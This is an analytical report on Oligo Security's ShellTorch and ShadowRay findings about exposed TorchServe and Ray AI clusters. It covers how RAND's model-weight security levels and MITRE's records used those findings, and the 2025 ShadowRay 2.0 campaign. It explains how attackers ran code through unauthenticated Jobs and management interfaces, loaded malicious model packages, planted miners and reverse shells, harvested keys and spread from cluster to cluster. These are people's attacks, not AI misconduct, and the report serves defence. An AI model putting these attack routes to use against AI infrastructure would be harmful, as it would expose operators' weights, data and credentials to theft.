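# Oligo Security's findings and the debate on securing AI compute and model weights

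## What AI clusters hold, and what Oligo found in 2023 and 2024

Oligo Security is an Israeli company that sells software for protecting applications while they run. Its researchers also look for weaknesses in open-source programs, and in 2023 and 2024 they published two findings about programs that companies use to train and run AI models. The first, which they named ShellTorch, was a chain of flaws in TorchServe, a program for serving models to users. The second, ShadowRay, was a series of attacks on machines running Ray, a framework that spreads AI work over many computers. In both cases Oligo found machines on the public internet that anyone could access without logging in, and criminals had already gained access to machines running Ray. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, cited both findings in its 2024 report on protecting AI models from theft.

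### What a cluster holds

Model weights are the numbers that a neural network learns in training. A large language model has billions of them, stored in ordinary files. Training can take months on thousands of processors, but the weights can be copied as easily as any other large file, and anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's involvement.

A model of that size doesn't fit in the memory of one machine, so developers use a cluster, a group of machines (nodes) that share a computing job. The nodes need access to the weights, either on their own disks or in cloud storage, and for training they also need the data. Oligo Security's *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised* describes AI environments that also hold access keys for outside services, such as OpenAI or the model-sharing site Hugging Face, in a form that any program on the machine can read. Many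 also connect to company databases so that models can answer questions from them. Computing time on the machines is also worth stealing, because their graphics processors (GPUs) are expensive and, in early 2024, were often out of stock.

All this sits together because a program can't train on data it can't reach. But someone who breaks in to use the processors is then in the same cluster as the weights and the passwords.

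Ray is open-source software for running programs across such a cluster, and the company Anyscale maintains it. A developer writes a program in Python, and Ray divides the work among the nodes. Anyscale names Uber, Amazon and OpenAI among Ray's users, and VentureBeat reported that OpenAI used it to train GPT-3. Developers submit work through Ray's Jobs API, which is designed to run almost any code on the cluster, including operating-system commands. Anyone who can reach Ray's dashboard, a web page that shows what the cluster is doing, can also reach the Jobs API.

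TorchServe is used after a model is finished. It is one of the tools built around PyTorch, the most popular toolkit for building neural networks, and was maintained by Amazon and Meta. It loads a model and answers requests through three interfaces. One takes queries and returns predictions, and another reports performance figures. The third, the management interface, loads, removes and replaces models, which the public has no need to do.

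The words for what can happen to such machines are easy to blur, and much of the press coverage of Oligo's work did blur them:

- An *exposed* machine is one that strangers can reach from the internet. A scan is enough to show it.
- A *compromised* machine is one that an attacker has taken over. Showing that takes traces of the intruder, such as logs or running programs.
- Data are *exfiltrated* when an attacker has copied them out. For weights, the evidence would be a record of the copying, or the copy itself turning up somewhere else.

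### ShellTorch

Oligo reported three TorchServe flaws to Amazon and Meta on 23 July 2023 and published them at the start of October. Oligo said an attacker could use the flaws one after another.

By default, TorchServe's management interface accepted connections from every network and required no login, which gave attackers a way in. The documentation wrongly said that only the machine itself could connect. Oligo Security pointed out in a later technical account that a start-up script also printed the local address on the screen. An operator who had read the manual and watched the program start would reasonably have thought that outside connections were blocked.

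The next flaw is CVE-2023-43654 in the CVE list, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. The management interface can fetch a model from a web address, a feature meant for a company's own cloud storage. TorchServe allowed all addresses by default. Operators could restrict them, but the documentation listed that setting under performance tuning. A TorchServe model package contains Python code as well as weights, and the server runs that code when it loads the model, so an attacker could run code on the server by getting it to load a malicious model.

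The third weakness, CVE-2022-1471, was in SnakeYAML, the Java library TorchServe used to read the configuration file inside a model package. TorchServe let the library build any kind of software object the file described, so a crafted file could run code on the server. The library's flaw was well known by then. Oligo's later account showed that an attacker didn't need it, because the open interface and unrestricted fetching were enough on their own. The researchers also found a fourth bug: TorchServe unpacked archives without checking that the files stayed in their intended folder.

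Oligo also found the defaults in the ready-made software packages that Amazon and Google offered for running PyTorch models, and in open-source projects built on TorchServe, such as KServe and Kubeflow. AWS's *Reported TorchServe Issue (CVE-2023-43654)* (2023) listed users of SageMaker, a service in which Amazon runs the server for customers, as unaffected and advised others to update.

The number of open servers is less certain than the headlines suggested. TorchServe's management interface answers an empty request with a distinctive error message. Oligo searched for that message in Censys, a search engine for internet-connected machines, and found thousands of servers. Its own scanner found tens of thousands of addresses. Oligo uses both figures and doesn't explain the gap. The owners included Fortune 500 companies and national governments. Both figures are counts of exposed machines, not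 break-ins. Oligo wrote that it was "able to compromise TorchServe servers around the world", but its published demonstration runs on a test copy of the software, and it reported no trace of an intruder on anyone's server.

Oligo and the PyTorch developers also disagreed about how severe the fetching flaw was. Severity scores run from 0 to 10. Oligo cited a score of 9.8, "critical", from the US National Vulnerability Database. The developers gave it 7.2, "high", in an advisory that CERT-Renater, a French academic security team, reproduced in its *Note d'Information No. 2023/VULN369* (2023). Both scores are for an attacker on the network with no login. The developers rated the possible damage to secrecy and system integrity as low and the damage to availability as nil, while the 9.8 is based on high damage to all three. In effect, the developers scored an unwanted download, while the 9.8 covers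 what happens when the download is a program that the server then runs. Given how TorchServe loads models, the higher score seems right. The flaw's entry in GCVE (2023), a public vulnerability database, also includes a 10.0 from GitHub, which registered the flaw. Nobody disputed the parsing flaw, which the developers themselves scored at 9.9.

TorchServe's developers addressed the flaws in stages. Version 0.8.2, released on 28 August 2023, fixed the parsing of configuration files. It only added a warning about the fetching flaw, because the developers held that users were responsible for choosing which addresses to permit. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Multiple Critical Vulnerabilities in Python TorchServe Library* (2023) announced a security update for one flaw and "workaround measures" for the other. On 2 October, about a day before the story broke, Meta stopped leaving the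 management interface open by default. A Meta spokesperson said in SecurityWeek's *Critical TorchServe Flaws Could Expose AI Infrastructure of Major Companies* that the August patches had made the attack chain "moot". That is hard to reconcile with Oligo's timeline, in which the interface stayed open by default for another five weeks and unrestricted fetching remained after both changes.

In July 2024 AWS's *Issue with PyTorch TorchServe* (2024) disclosed more flaws of the same kinds. TorchServe's check on model addresses had a gap, and its default settings left two more ports unrestricted. TorchServe has since made a login token compulsory by default and switched off remote model loading. But development has stopped, and PyTorch's *TorchServe* page warns users to expect no more security patches.

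In October 2023, neither Amazon nor Oligo reported any exploitation of ShellTorch, according to The Record's *AWS warns of 'ShellTorch' issue affecting code related to AI models*. The security company Rapid7 soon added a working exploit to Metasploit, a widely used toolkit for testing attacks, which let people with little skill use the method. Decoy servers run by the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit, later logged attempts to exploit the fetching flaw from 26 November 2025 to 20 October 2026, with 48 connections on the last day. GCVE lists the flaw as exploited on that basis, though attempts on decoys don't show that anyone has compromised a real system. As of 20 October 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA had not added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities.

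### ShadowRay

Attackers were already exploiting Ray when Oligo investigated it. In late 2023 the security companies Bishop Fox and Protect AI and the researcher Sierra Haex reported five flaws to Anyscale, which fixed four. The fifth, CVE-2023-48022, was that the Jobs API did not check who was submitting a job, so anyone who could reach the dashboard over a network could run code on the cluster. Anyscale intends Ray for closed networks and denies that this is a vulnerability, but many of the published templates for installing Ray opened the dashboard to all networks. The CVE entry is labelled "disputed". Many scanning tools skip disputed entries, so companies that relied on those tools had no warning, which is why Oligo calls it a "shadow" vulnerability.

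Oligo announced that attackers were using the gap, and called this the first known case of attackers exploiting AI workloads through flaws in AI infrastructure. R Street Institute's *Lessons Learned from the "ShadowRay" Campaign* dates the announcement to 26 March 2024.

A Ray dashboard shows visitors the history of the jobs that the cluster has run. Oligo Security examined those histories on exposed clusters and found intruders' jobs in them. The command that starts a cryptocurrency miner usually includes the attacker's account name and the mining pool, a service through which many miners combine their computing power. Oligo looked up one such account on its pool's public leaderboard, where it ranked 148th out of 3,216. The researchers also checked public records for the internet addresses the intruders had used, and they looked up one of the scripts on VirusTotal, a service that scans files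 with dozens of antivirus programs. None of the 59 programs flagged the script.

The earliest trace of exploitation dates from 5 September 2023, when, according to a job record, someone opened a reverse shell on a Ray cluster, making the machine connect out to the attacker and take commands. As SecurityWeek noted, this was about two months before the public learned of the flaw. Public scanning data offers weaker evidence for the same date. Someone installed the first miner Oligo noticed on 21 February 2024, and the scans showed that the machine's address had been accepting connections on the relevant port since 5 September, but this proves only that the port was open. Oligo's figure of "at least 7 months" of exploitation is rounded up slightly, since 5 September to 26 March is 203 days.

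Oligo directly observed several kinds of miners, some of which ran only in memory and left no file on the disk, and reverse shells, some still active. It also found from job histories that attackers had several times read the file of password hashes, the scrambled form in which a Linux machine stores its users' passwords. Because it saw similar patterns across the clusters, Oligo suspected that the same attackers were behind many of the break-ins. It thought they were probably an established group but named nobody.

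The researchers also found working keys on compromised machines to production databases, cloud accounts, Slack, the payment company Stripe, OpenAI and Hugging Face. An intruder on those machines could have read the keys as easily as Oligo did, and victims would be prudent to assume that one did. Oligo writes of a "trove" of leaked information, but it describes only what attackers could do with each key. They could drain a payment account, download a database, or replace a company's models on Hugging Face with doctored ones, though Oligo documents no case of any of these.

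Oligo reports that attackers had compromised production AI workloads, and that an attacker "could" therefore steal models, degrade their accuracy or tamper with them during training, but it doesn't report that anyone did. Some of the press presented the possibility as fact. Techzine wrote in *Large-scale attack on Ray framework exposes AI security risks* that the attack "has led to manipulated models". Oligo showed that attackers compromised clusters and exfiltrated password hashes, but not that they exfiltrated weights.

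The job histories could easily have missed a theft of weights, because they record only what comes in through the Jobs API. An attacker with a reverse shell can copy a directory of weights without the command appearing there. However, the intruders Oligo could see behaved as if they wanted processor time.

The scale of the campaign is unclear, partly because Oligo's wording varies. In its post, Oligo refers to both "thousands" of compromised Ray servers and "hundreds of compromised clusters". Both can be true because each cluster contains many machines, but Oligo doesn't say that it counted this way. Its victim figures also vary, from thousands of companies and servers exposed in the summary to hundreds of companies further down. The Record used the larger number in its headline, *Thousands of companies using Ray framework exposed to cyberattacks, researchers say*. Oligo gave its most concrete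 figure in response to a reporter, telling TechTarget for *Unpatched flaw in Anyscale's Ray AI framework under attack* that it had observed "around 500 IPs that were exposed", perhaps belonging to hundreds of organizations. One address can represent a whole cluster, so this figure fits hundreds of clusters much better than thousands of companies.

Anyscale told TechTarget that, to its knowledge, none of its customers had reported related malicious activity. This does little to contradict Oligo's findings, which expressly excluded the hosted product that Anyscale's customers pay for. The victims were running the free version themselves.

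### The estimate of almost a billion dollars

Oligo has a commercial interest in the danger it describes. It sells a tool that monitors software as it runs, and it argues in its ShadowRay post that a rival approach, scanning code before it runs, can't detect this kind of attack. In both the ShellTorch and ShadowRay announcements, it invites readers to book a briefing. This doesn't make the job records false. Amazon credited Oligo with finding the TorchServe flaws, and Bishop Fox had described the gap in Ray before Oligo did. But Oligo's interest is a reason to be careful with numbers that no outsider can check, including the most quoted one, which is a sum of money.

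Oligo Security estimated that the machines and computing power that "might have been compromised" were worth almost a billion dollars, based on the clusters it had seen in the preceding few weeks. It didn't publish a machine count or show its calculation. The only price it gives is for renting a GPU machine on demand from Amazon, which could reach $858,480 a year, or $98 an hour. At that price, a billion dollars would correspond to attackers controlling about 1,165 of the most expensive machines for a full year.

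A few hundred clusters could contain that many machines, but they may not all have been the most expensive kind. One compromised machine that Oligo shows had Nvidia A6000 cards, workstation processors that rent for far less than the top of Amazon's range. If the average machine cost $10 an hour, it would take more than 11,400 of them to reach a billion dollars.

The estimate also covers too long a period, since it gives the price of renting such hardware for a year. Even if attackers had held all 1,165 machines for the 203 days from the first known break-in until publication, renting them for that time would come to about $556 million at the top price. The first miner that Oligo noticed had been running for only five weeks. Oligo gives no figure for what the miners earned or what the break-ins cost any of the victims.

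## How RAND and MITRE used the findings

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* came out in May 2024, about two months after Oligo announced the attacks on Ray. It covers how the companies that build the most advanced AI models could stop others from stealing the weights. Its lead author, Sella Nevo, directs RAND's Meselson Center, which works on risks from biological threats and new technologies.

RAND argues for concentrating on weights partly because models are expensive to train. Training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief with the weights avoids that expense and can run the model for less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments), without the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

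### How the framework works

RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts according to its methods chapter, or 31 according to its conclusion. Fourteen of them worked at frontier AI companies, and others came from national security agencies and the security industry. The researchers also drew on written sources. The appendix that describes the attacks has 211 notes, many of them citing press reports and companies' blog posts.

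They used this material to list 38 attack vectors in nine groups, ranging from unpatched software and phishing to bribery and military takeover. They usually included a vector because there was a documented case of someone using it successfully. Without one, either most of the experts who commented on the vector had to consider it new but likely, or several had to say that secret cases existed.

RAND then sorted attackers into five categories of "operational capacity" by the resources they can put into one operation:

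| Category | Typical attackers | People and time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs, and skilled hackers attacking at random | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates, and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million |
| OC4 | Leading state-sponsored groups on standard operations | 100 people, a year | Up to $10 million |
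| OC5 | The most capable states on top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years | Up to $1 billion |

Insiders have far less money and expertise than a syndicate. OC3 includes both because insiders already have access and defending against either costs about the same.

Each pair of attack vector and attacker type has a feasibility score from 1 to 5. The score gives the chance that one such attacker succeeds against one target, in bands of 20 percentage points, from up to 20 percent for a 1 to more than 80 percent for a 5. The target is an average technology company with only basic defences. Success means getting closer to the weights, even if other obstacles remain, so a 4 for phishing doesn't mean a 60 to 80 percent chance of stealing a model.

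The scores are judgements. Experts gave estimates, RAND showed them provisional scores, and some of them debated the scores in workshops. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors. They largely agreed about ordinary hacking by weaker attackers, and agreed that nobody knew much about how feasible AI-specific attacks were.

Each of RAND's five security levels corresponds to a category of attacker, so SL1 should stop OC1, SL2 should stop OC2, and so on. RAND generally introduces a measure against an attack vector at the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 on that vector. It offers the levels as rough benchmarks, not a standard, and wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

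### Where Oligo appears

Appendix A of RAND's report includes both of Oligo's findings among its examples of attacks specific to AI. It appropriately lists ShellTorch under "discovering existing vulnerabilities" in the machine learning stack, the layers of software and hardware on which models run. RAND's one-line description accurately presents ShellTorch as a way to execute code on TorchServe and does not claim that it had victims.

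ShadowRay is an example of "intentional machine learning supply chain compromise". The scores for both vectors are below, with two others that matter for Ray:

| Vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing vulnerabilities in the machine learning stack | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Intentional machine learning supply chain compromise | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Incorrect configuration or security policy | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
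| Reported but not fully patched vulnerabilities | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

RAND writes that "several vulnerabilities" in Ray allowed attackers to compromise models, gain access to sensitive data and steal computing power for mining cryptocurrency. Oligo documented the mining and saw attackers reading password hashes, but the rest of RAND's sentence goes further than its source. Oligo traced the attacks to only one of the five flaws researchers had reported in Ray, CVE-2023-48022. Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) name the same single flaw in *ShadowRay 2.0*, Oligo's account of a later campaign.

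Oligo described compromising models as something an intruder could do. The phrase "allowed attackers to compromise models" might mean only that, but because it appears next to the mining, which did happen, most readers will think models were compromised too. R Street Institute similarly went beyond what Oligo described when it wrote that the attackers "showcased the ability to tamper with AI models".

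RAND's choice of heading for the Ray case is a bigger problem than the wording. The case appears under the supply chain vector, which covers attackers who undermine the components an AI developer relies on. The neighbouring example fits that description. Someone replaced a component of PyTorch's pre-release version with a malicious package, which stole data from the machines of developers who installed it. The Ray victims, by contrast, installed the genuine software, and attackers then used a feature that Anyscale had built into it.

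Two other headings suit the case better. One is reported but unpatched vulnerabilities, which include flaws for which the vendor has provided no patch. RAND warns that keeping software up to date is not enough against these. The other is incorrect configuration, for which RAND cites an attacker who held to ransom nearly 23,000 MongoDB databases that their owners had left open without a password. The right heading for Ray depends on whether the missing login is a flaw or a design choice, which Oligo and Anyscale disagree about.

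The closest parallel in the appendix is nearly the same as the Ray case but six years earlier, and it appears under another heading, on alternative and less secure ways of gaining access. Hundreds of organizations, including Tesla, had left the administration consoles of Kubernetes, a program for managing clusters, open to the internet without a password. The appendix cites a 2018 article about criminals who mined cryptocurrency on Tesla's machines.

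The label matters because people use it to choose defences. A company guards against supply chain compromise by checking the reputation of its software and the security of its suppliers. Ray would have passed those checks because it was genuine, popular and in use at OpenAI. Installing updates wouldn't have helped either. Techzine warned in March 2024 that the danger could persist even in a fully patched Ray, then at version 2.10.0. Blocking outsiders' network access to the dashboard, and checking that it stayed blocked, would have closed the hole.

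Classifying the attack as a supply chain compromise also makes it look harder than it was. Under RAND's rule, defences against supply chain compromise can wait until SL2 because amateurs score 1 on it, but defences against incorrect configuration should start at SL1 because amateurs score 2. One person with a few days and $1,000 could easily find an open Ray dashboard and submit a job to it.

None of this weakens the framework much. Its scores came from experts rather than a count of examples, and the supply chain vector has better examples than Ray to support it. However, a security team that looks up ShadowRay in the appendix could be misled into auditing its suppliers.

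### An exposed cluster at SL1, SL2 and SL3

Suppose a company trains a large model on a Ray cluster. Every node can read the weights, and the installation template has exposed the dashboard to the internet. An intruder finds the dashboard with a scan and submits a job that copies the weights to an outside server.

The SL1 measure that could stop the intruder is a firewall whose rules block outside connections to the dashboard. But RAND asks only that the company have a firewall, and an operator who followed an open template may well have opened the port deliberately. The only item under "configuration management" at this level is that unattended screens should lock.

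Most of the other SL1 measures would not stop or reveal the attack. Multifactor authentication protects accounts, but the Jobs API doesn't require an account. Access controls and encryption must let the cluster read the weights for training, so they would also let an intruder's job read them, because it runs with the cluster's permissions. The access log would record the theft as the cluster reading its own files. An internal review might find the open port, but SL1 requires only one review a year, and the attacks Oligo traced went on for 203 days before it published its findings.

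SL2 does stop this intruder. It lets people work with the weights, or with code that can access them, only from the internal network or through a virtual private network (an encrypted connection into it), and they must log in with a hardware security key. Under these rules, a stranger could not reach the Ray dashboard. If someone exposed the dashboard by mistake, the security team's continuous monitoring of critical settings should reveal it, as should the test that an outside firm must run before the company treats the system as secure.

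The remaining attackers are those who can get inside the network first. RAND gives crime syndicates a 5 for social engineering, which includes phishing, against a company with SL1 defences. Once inside, they would find a Jobs API that still runs anyone's code, unless the company had added a login. A disgruntled employee would already be inside, and SL2 doesn't cover insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

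SL3 starts from the assumption that someone hostile is already inside, so even authorized researchers can't read the weights directly. They may run their own code next to the weights only on an isolated network or on a machine that limits how much data can leave. RAND gives 400 kilobytes an hour as an example of such a limit. At that rate, copying a one-terabyte model would take about 285 years, and an intruder who stayed for 203 days would copy less than two gigabytes, or 0.2 percent of it. Companies should assume that the effective size is at least ten times smaller, because a thief can store each weight less precisely and still have a usable model. At a tenth of the size, copying the model would still take about 28 years.

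This protection works only if the model is large. A model with seven billion weights, stored at four bits each, takes up 3.5 gigabytes, which an attacker could copy out within a year. RAND concedes that limiting output may stop working if much smaller models become dangerous. It also says that many existing workflows, including popular debugging software, don't meet its SL3 rules because they give full access to the weights. Ray's Jobs API, which is designed to run almost any code on the cluster, wouldn't meet them either unless the company enclosed the whole cluster.

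A cap on output would do little against the intruders Oligo saw, because a cryptocurrency miner uses a lot of processor time but sends out very little data. The SL2 network rule protects both the weights and the processors, while the SL3 cap protects only the weights, the sole subject of RAND's report. Source code and research notes could also be sent out at 400 kilobytes an hour. A later RAND report extends the framework to these "algorithmic insights", with 44 attack vectors and a separate set of five security levels.

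With everything in SL3 in place, the attackers left are by definition those in OC4 and OC5, which means states.

### Nevo's warning and the known leaks

In August 2024 Nevo discussed the research on the 80,000 Hours podcast (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*). He called machine learning infrastructure "shockingly insecure", more so than other kinds of software, and blamed the rush to market. He said that hardly anyone audits the built-in software of graphics processors, and that training programs depend on enormous amounts of other people's code.

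Nevo added that some of the infrastructure everyone in the field relies on has a notice in its documentation that it is "not meant to be used in a secure environment". He didn't name Ray, and the description fits it only loosely, since Anyscale says nearly the opposite, that Ray should be used *only* in a secure environment. The two disclaimers have much the same practical effect because both leave protection to the user.

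The leaks that RAND knew of did not involve insecure frameworks. RAND counted at least one leading model, and perhaps two, that had leaked irreversibly. Meta was sharing LLaMA with approved researchers when, in March 2023, someone posted the weights on the message board 4chan. In January 2024 a model called Miqu appeared online, and the chief executive of the French company Mistral confirmed that it was an early version of one of Mistral's models. He said that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it.

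In both cases the developer had given the weights to outsiders, so no one needed to break in. Nevo calculates this kind of risk in Rodriguez and Harris. If a company gives 50 employees full access to the weights and is 98 percent sure that each one won't leak them, the chance that at least one will is almost two in three.

The LLaMA and Miqu leaks don't show that weights leak through people and not through open servers. They are only two cases, and they are known because the leakers published the models. A criminal who copied a model from a Ray cluster and kept it, or sold it privately, would leave no such sign. The two leaks do show that the route Oligo found is not the only one. A company could close every dashboard it has and still lose its weights to a customer's employee.

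### MITRE's two records

MITRE is an American non-profit that runs the CVE list and keeps two public catalogues of attacks. ATT&CK covers attacks on computer systems in general, and ATLAS, modelled on it, covers attacks on AI. MITRE added ShadowRay to ATLAS in September 2024 as case study AML.CS0023, and to ATT&CK on 2 December 2024 as campaign C0045.

The ATLAS case study separates what happened from what could have happened. PromptRiskDB's *ShadowRay*, a copy of the case study on another site, breaks the attack into seven steps. Intruders "could" collect models and data, and could use stolen Hugging Face keys to replace a company's models with malicious ones. The researchers observed only readable keys, reverse shells, miners, and companies' AI programs running on open clusters.

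MITRE was less careful when it announced the case study. In *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI*, Colter, Bendelac and colleagues (2024) titled it a "data leak" and put the "user cost to pay for hijacked machines and compute time" at almost $1 billion. Oligo's figure was the value of machines and computing power that might have been compromised, but the announcement presented it as an amount the victims had to pay.

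The ATT&CK entry stays closer to what the attackers did. MITRE ATT&CK's *ShadowRay* (2024) lists ten techniques and includes some details that the summaries leave out. The attackers ran a miner called XMRig, encoded their Python code to disguise it, and downloaded a tool for gaining full control of a machine. None of the ten techniques is stealing a model or tampering with one. The entry dates the campaign from September 2023, the date of the earliest trace Oligo found, to March 2024, when Oligo announced its findings. The "last seen" date therefore doesn't mean that the attacks stopped then.

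Neither of MITRE's records adds evidence to Oligo's. The machine-readable version of MITRE ATT&CK's entry, *ShadowRay (C0045)*, cites Oligo's March 2024 post for all ten techniques. The entry's outside contributors worked for the Japanese technology company NEC, but it includes no observations of theirs. The ATLAS case study credits its observations to Oligo's researchers. RAND's sentence on Ray also cites only the March 2024 post, so RAND, ATLAS and ATT&CK all rely on Oligo and are not three separate confirmations.

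Independent evidence would have to come from a victim, a cloud provider or another security company. In the same month as the ATLAS case study, MITRE opened a website where organizations can share anonymized reports of attacks on their AI systems, but neither of MITRE's ShadowRay records cites a victim's report.

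## The second Ray campaign and the dispute over insecure defaults, 2025 to 2026

Anyscale published *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) on 30 November 2023, just after researchers disclosed five flaws in Ray. In it, Anyscale explained why it would not fix CVE-2023-48022, the only one it had left open, and refused to call it a vulnerability or even a bug. Oligo later found criminals using that flaw on open Ray clusters, and Anyscale was still defending its position when a second wave of attacks came in 2025.

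### The dispute over CVE-2023-48022

Anyscale argues that Ray is meant to let users run code remotely, although in most software a flaw that allowed this would be among the most serious. Anyscale therefore places the security boundary at the edge of the network around the cluster, allows everyone inside it to run code, and tells operators to keep untrusted machines outside.

Anyscale applied this reasoning even to a flaw that it fixed. It agreed that the Ray dashboard had a bug, since a malformed web address could make it run code. But it reasoned that the bug gave attackers no new ability, because anyone able to send that address could already run the same code through the dashboard in the normal way.

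Anyscale had considered adding a login but held back because it feared users would rely on a "facade of security" and neglect to secure the network around the cluster. It accepted that "reasonable minds can differ" and promised to add a login in a future release as an extra layer of defence, but gave no date.

The logic holds if the network is closed, and Oligo doesn't deny this. Lumelsky and Elbaz write that Ray's behaviour is safe in a trusted environment and that the attackers "just used Ray's features as designed". Oligo objects that in practice many users leave the network open, often by following a published template, and that scanners which skip disputed entries don't warn them.

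Anyscale's later advice supports the point about templates. In *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*, Anyscale employee Emre Saglam (2026) told users to check their cluster configurations, container images and installation charts for dashboards open to every network.

In eSecurity Planet's *ShadowRay Vulnerability*, Neil Carpenter of the security company Orca Security suggested that if Ray wasn't going to require a login, it could at least block connections from outside the immediate network by default. Anyscale's worry about a facade doesn't apply here, because this default would enforce the isolation that Anyscale recommends. In 2024, Anyscale offered a tool that checks whether a cluster's ports are open, which a spokesperson told VentureBeat would help users "avoid accidental exposure". A safer default would also protect operators who don't think to run the tool.

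The two companies largely agree on what users should do. Lumelsky and Elbaz recommend Anyscale's checking tool, a firewall, and a login in front of the dashboard. They tell readers that "the technical burden of securing open source is yours", which is close to Anyscale's position. The companies disagree about whether Anyscale should also protect users who ignore this advice.

### How ShadowRay 2.0 spread

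Oligo returned to Ray after noticing it in some customers' systems. In early November 2025 it found a new campaign that used the same gap, and on 18 November it published its findings as ShadowRay 2.0. It attributed the campaign to new attackers, who called themselves IronErn440, and thought the attackers might have been active since September 2024.

The attackers first sent a small test job to large numbers of internet addresses. Any open Ray cluster that ran the job contacted an outside logging service, which gave the attackers the cluster's address. They then submitted their real programs. When one failed, Ray's dashboard showed them the error message, and they corrected the code and tried again.

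The attackers needed only one open dashboard to take over a whole cluster. Their program got a list of working nodes from Ray and scheduled a job on each, as an ordinary user would. The compromised clusters then sent test jobs to other Ray dashboards to find more victims. Lumelsky and Elbaz compare this to a worm, a program that spreads by itself, and write of "exponential growth", but they give no count of infected clusters over time to support that claim.

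Most of the stolen computing power went into mining cryptocurrency. To avoid detection, the attackers disguised their miners as system programs and wrote code to claim only about 60 percent of a cluster's processors, but some clusters were running at 99 or 100 percent of processor capacity. On one machine, Ray's dashboard showed the graphics processors as idle while almost 24 gigabytes of their memory was in use. The attackers also shut down rival criminals' miners and used some machines to attack other servers by tying up their connections.

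One compromised cluster had more than 1,000 nodes. Oligo gives two prices for it, over $3 million a year and about $4 million a year. Even the higher price works out to no more than 46 cents an hour per machine, far below the $98 an hour that Oligo quoted when it valued the first campaign at almost a billion dollars. Oligo puts a single Nvidia A100 graphics processor at $3 to $4 an hour, so most of this cluster must have been ordinary, cheap machines.

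The attackers kept their programs on GitLab, a site where developers store and share code. Infected machines downloaded the current version every 15 minutes, so the attackers could update all of them by changing one file. Using GitLab also let Oligo watch the changes as they happened. GitLab removed the account on 5 November, after Oligo reported it, and by 10 November the attackers were using GitHub, a similar site. GitHub blocked them on 17 November, but they had a new account within two hours.

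Oligo thinks the attackers' quick return suggests automation, though a person with a spare copy of the files could also do it in two hours. Removing the accounts did not close any exposed dashboards, so the attackers could find open clusters again with the same test job. During the GitHub phase, they rose to first place among more than 100 miners in a new pool.

Oligo's headline claim was that the attackers had used AI to attack AI, based on the style of their code. The programs had long explanatory comments, even in parts the attackers had encoded to hide, and printed messages that served no purpose. One comment about suppressing warnings read like a reply to a request. The attackers later removed the comments from one version. Language models do write like this, and Oligo is probably right, but Oligo found no prompts and identified no model. The attackers took their method of entry from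 demonstrations others had published online, so if AI helped, it helped them adapt a known attack faster.

### Weight files within the attackers' reach

ShadowRay 2.0 came closer to model theft than anything Oligo had reported in 2024. On some compromised machines, Lumelsky and Elbaz found model weights that they described as proprietary and custom-made. Another server had access to a shared drive with a 240-gigabyte compressed archive of source code, models and datasets. Oligo described the archive as everything the affected company had been doing for the past few years.

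Oligo wrote that attackers "could steal" these files, the same wording it had used about models in 2024, but did not report that anyone had copied them. It did report that the attackers found and exfiltrated login details that gave full administrative rights to a MySQL database used by a production application. They had also searched for keys to Amazon's cloud.

They had time to take much more. On one cluster, a reverse shell stayed open for 22 hours, and copying 240 gigabytes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 32 minutes. An operator who found these intruders on a machine with weights would be wise to assume that the weights had been stolen, but Oligo observed no thefts of weights in this campaign.

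Oligo writes in a caption that the archive would expand to "petabytes", which is very unlikely. Even one petabyte would require compressing the files by a factor of more than 4,000, and model weights barely compress.

### What the figure of 230,000 counts

The most quoted figure from the report is its count of more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet. Lumelsky and Elbaz got the count from Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. They also give it as "over 200,000", and note that some of the servers were honeypots, decoys that security researchers set up to attract attackers. They say "a portion" of the servers were vulnerable or already compromised, but don't say how many.

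Others soon presented the exposed servers as victims. Hive Pro's *ShadowRay Strikes Back* described a campaign "to compromise over 200,000 exposed Ray servers globally". The same summary dated the campaign's discovery to September 2024, but Oligo thinks that is when the campaign may have started, more than a year before anyone found it.

Oligo also overstated its own earlier findings. In its 2025 report it wrote that the first attackers had used Ray servers to "exfiltrate data from live AI workloads", but its 2024 report had described the theft of models and databases only as a possibility.

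Even as a count of exposed machines, 230,000 is hard to reconcile with other figures. Censys' *Anyscale Ray Dashboard RCE vulnerability via API CVE-2023-48022* (2024) reported 315 affected hosts worldwide on 28 March 2024, two days after Oligo announced the first campaign. Oligo told a reporter at the time that it had seen around 500 exposed addresses. To reach 230,000 from either number, exposure would have had to grow several hundredfold in 20 months. Oligo's chart caption describes a tenfold increase, which would require a starting point of 20,000 or more, but its text gives a few thousand.

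Censys has also counted AI services of all kinds on the public internet, and found 183,000 addresses in October 2025 and more than 294,000 in early 2026, according to the trade news site Cybersecurity Dive. The October count, from a month before Oligo's report, is smaller than Oligo's figure for Ray alone. Cybersecurity Dive doesn't say whether Censys included Ray, so the two counts may not overlap much.

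Some of the growth is surely real, because many more companies were running AI systems in late 2025 than in early 2024. Decoys could account for much of the rest. Publicity around the first campaign gave security companies a reason to set up imitation Ray dashboards, and one operator can run them at many addresses. The 230,000 figure is therefore best understood as the number of addresses that Shodan identified as Ray. The number of real companies behind them is unknown.

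Anyscale announced its long-promised token-based authentication for Ray three days after Oligo's report. The announcement, *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* (Saglam, 2025), did not mention the campaign or the count.

### A login that was off by default

The login came with Ray 2.52.0 on 26 November 2025, almost exactly two years after Anyscale had promised it. Ray rejects requests from any node or user of a cluster that doesn't present a token, which is a secret string. Saglam had written that the login would be "opt-out", meaning on by default, but it was released off by default.

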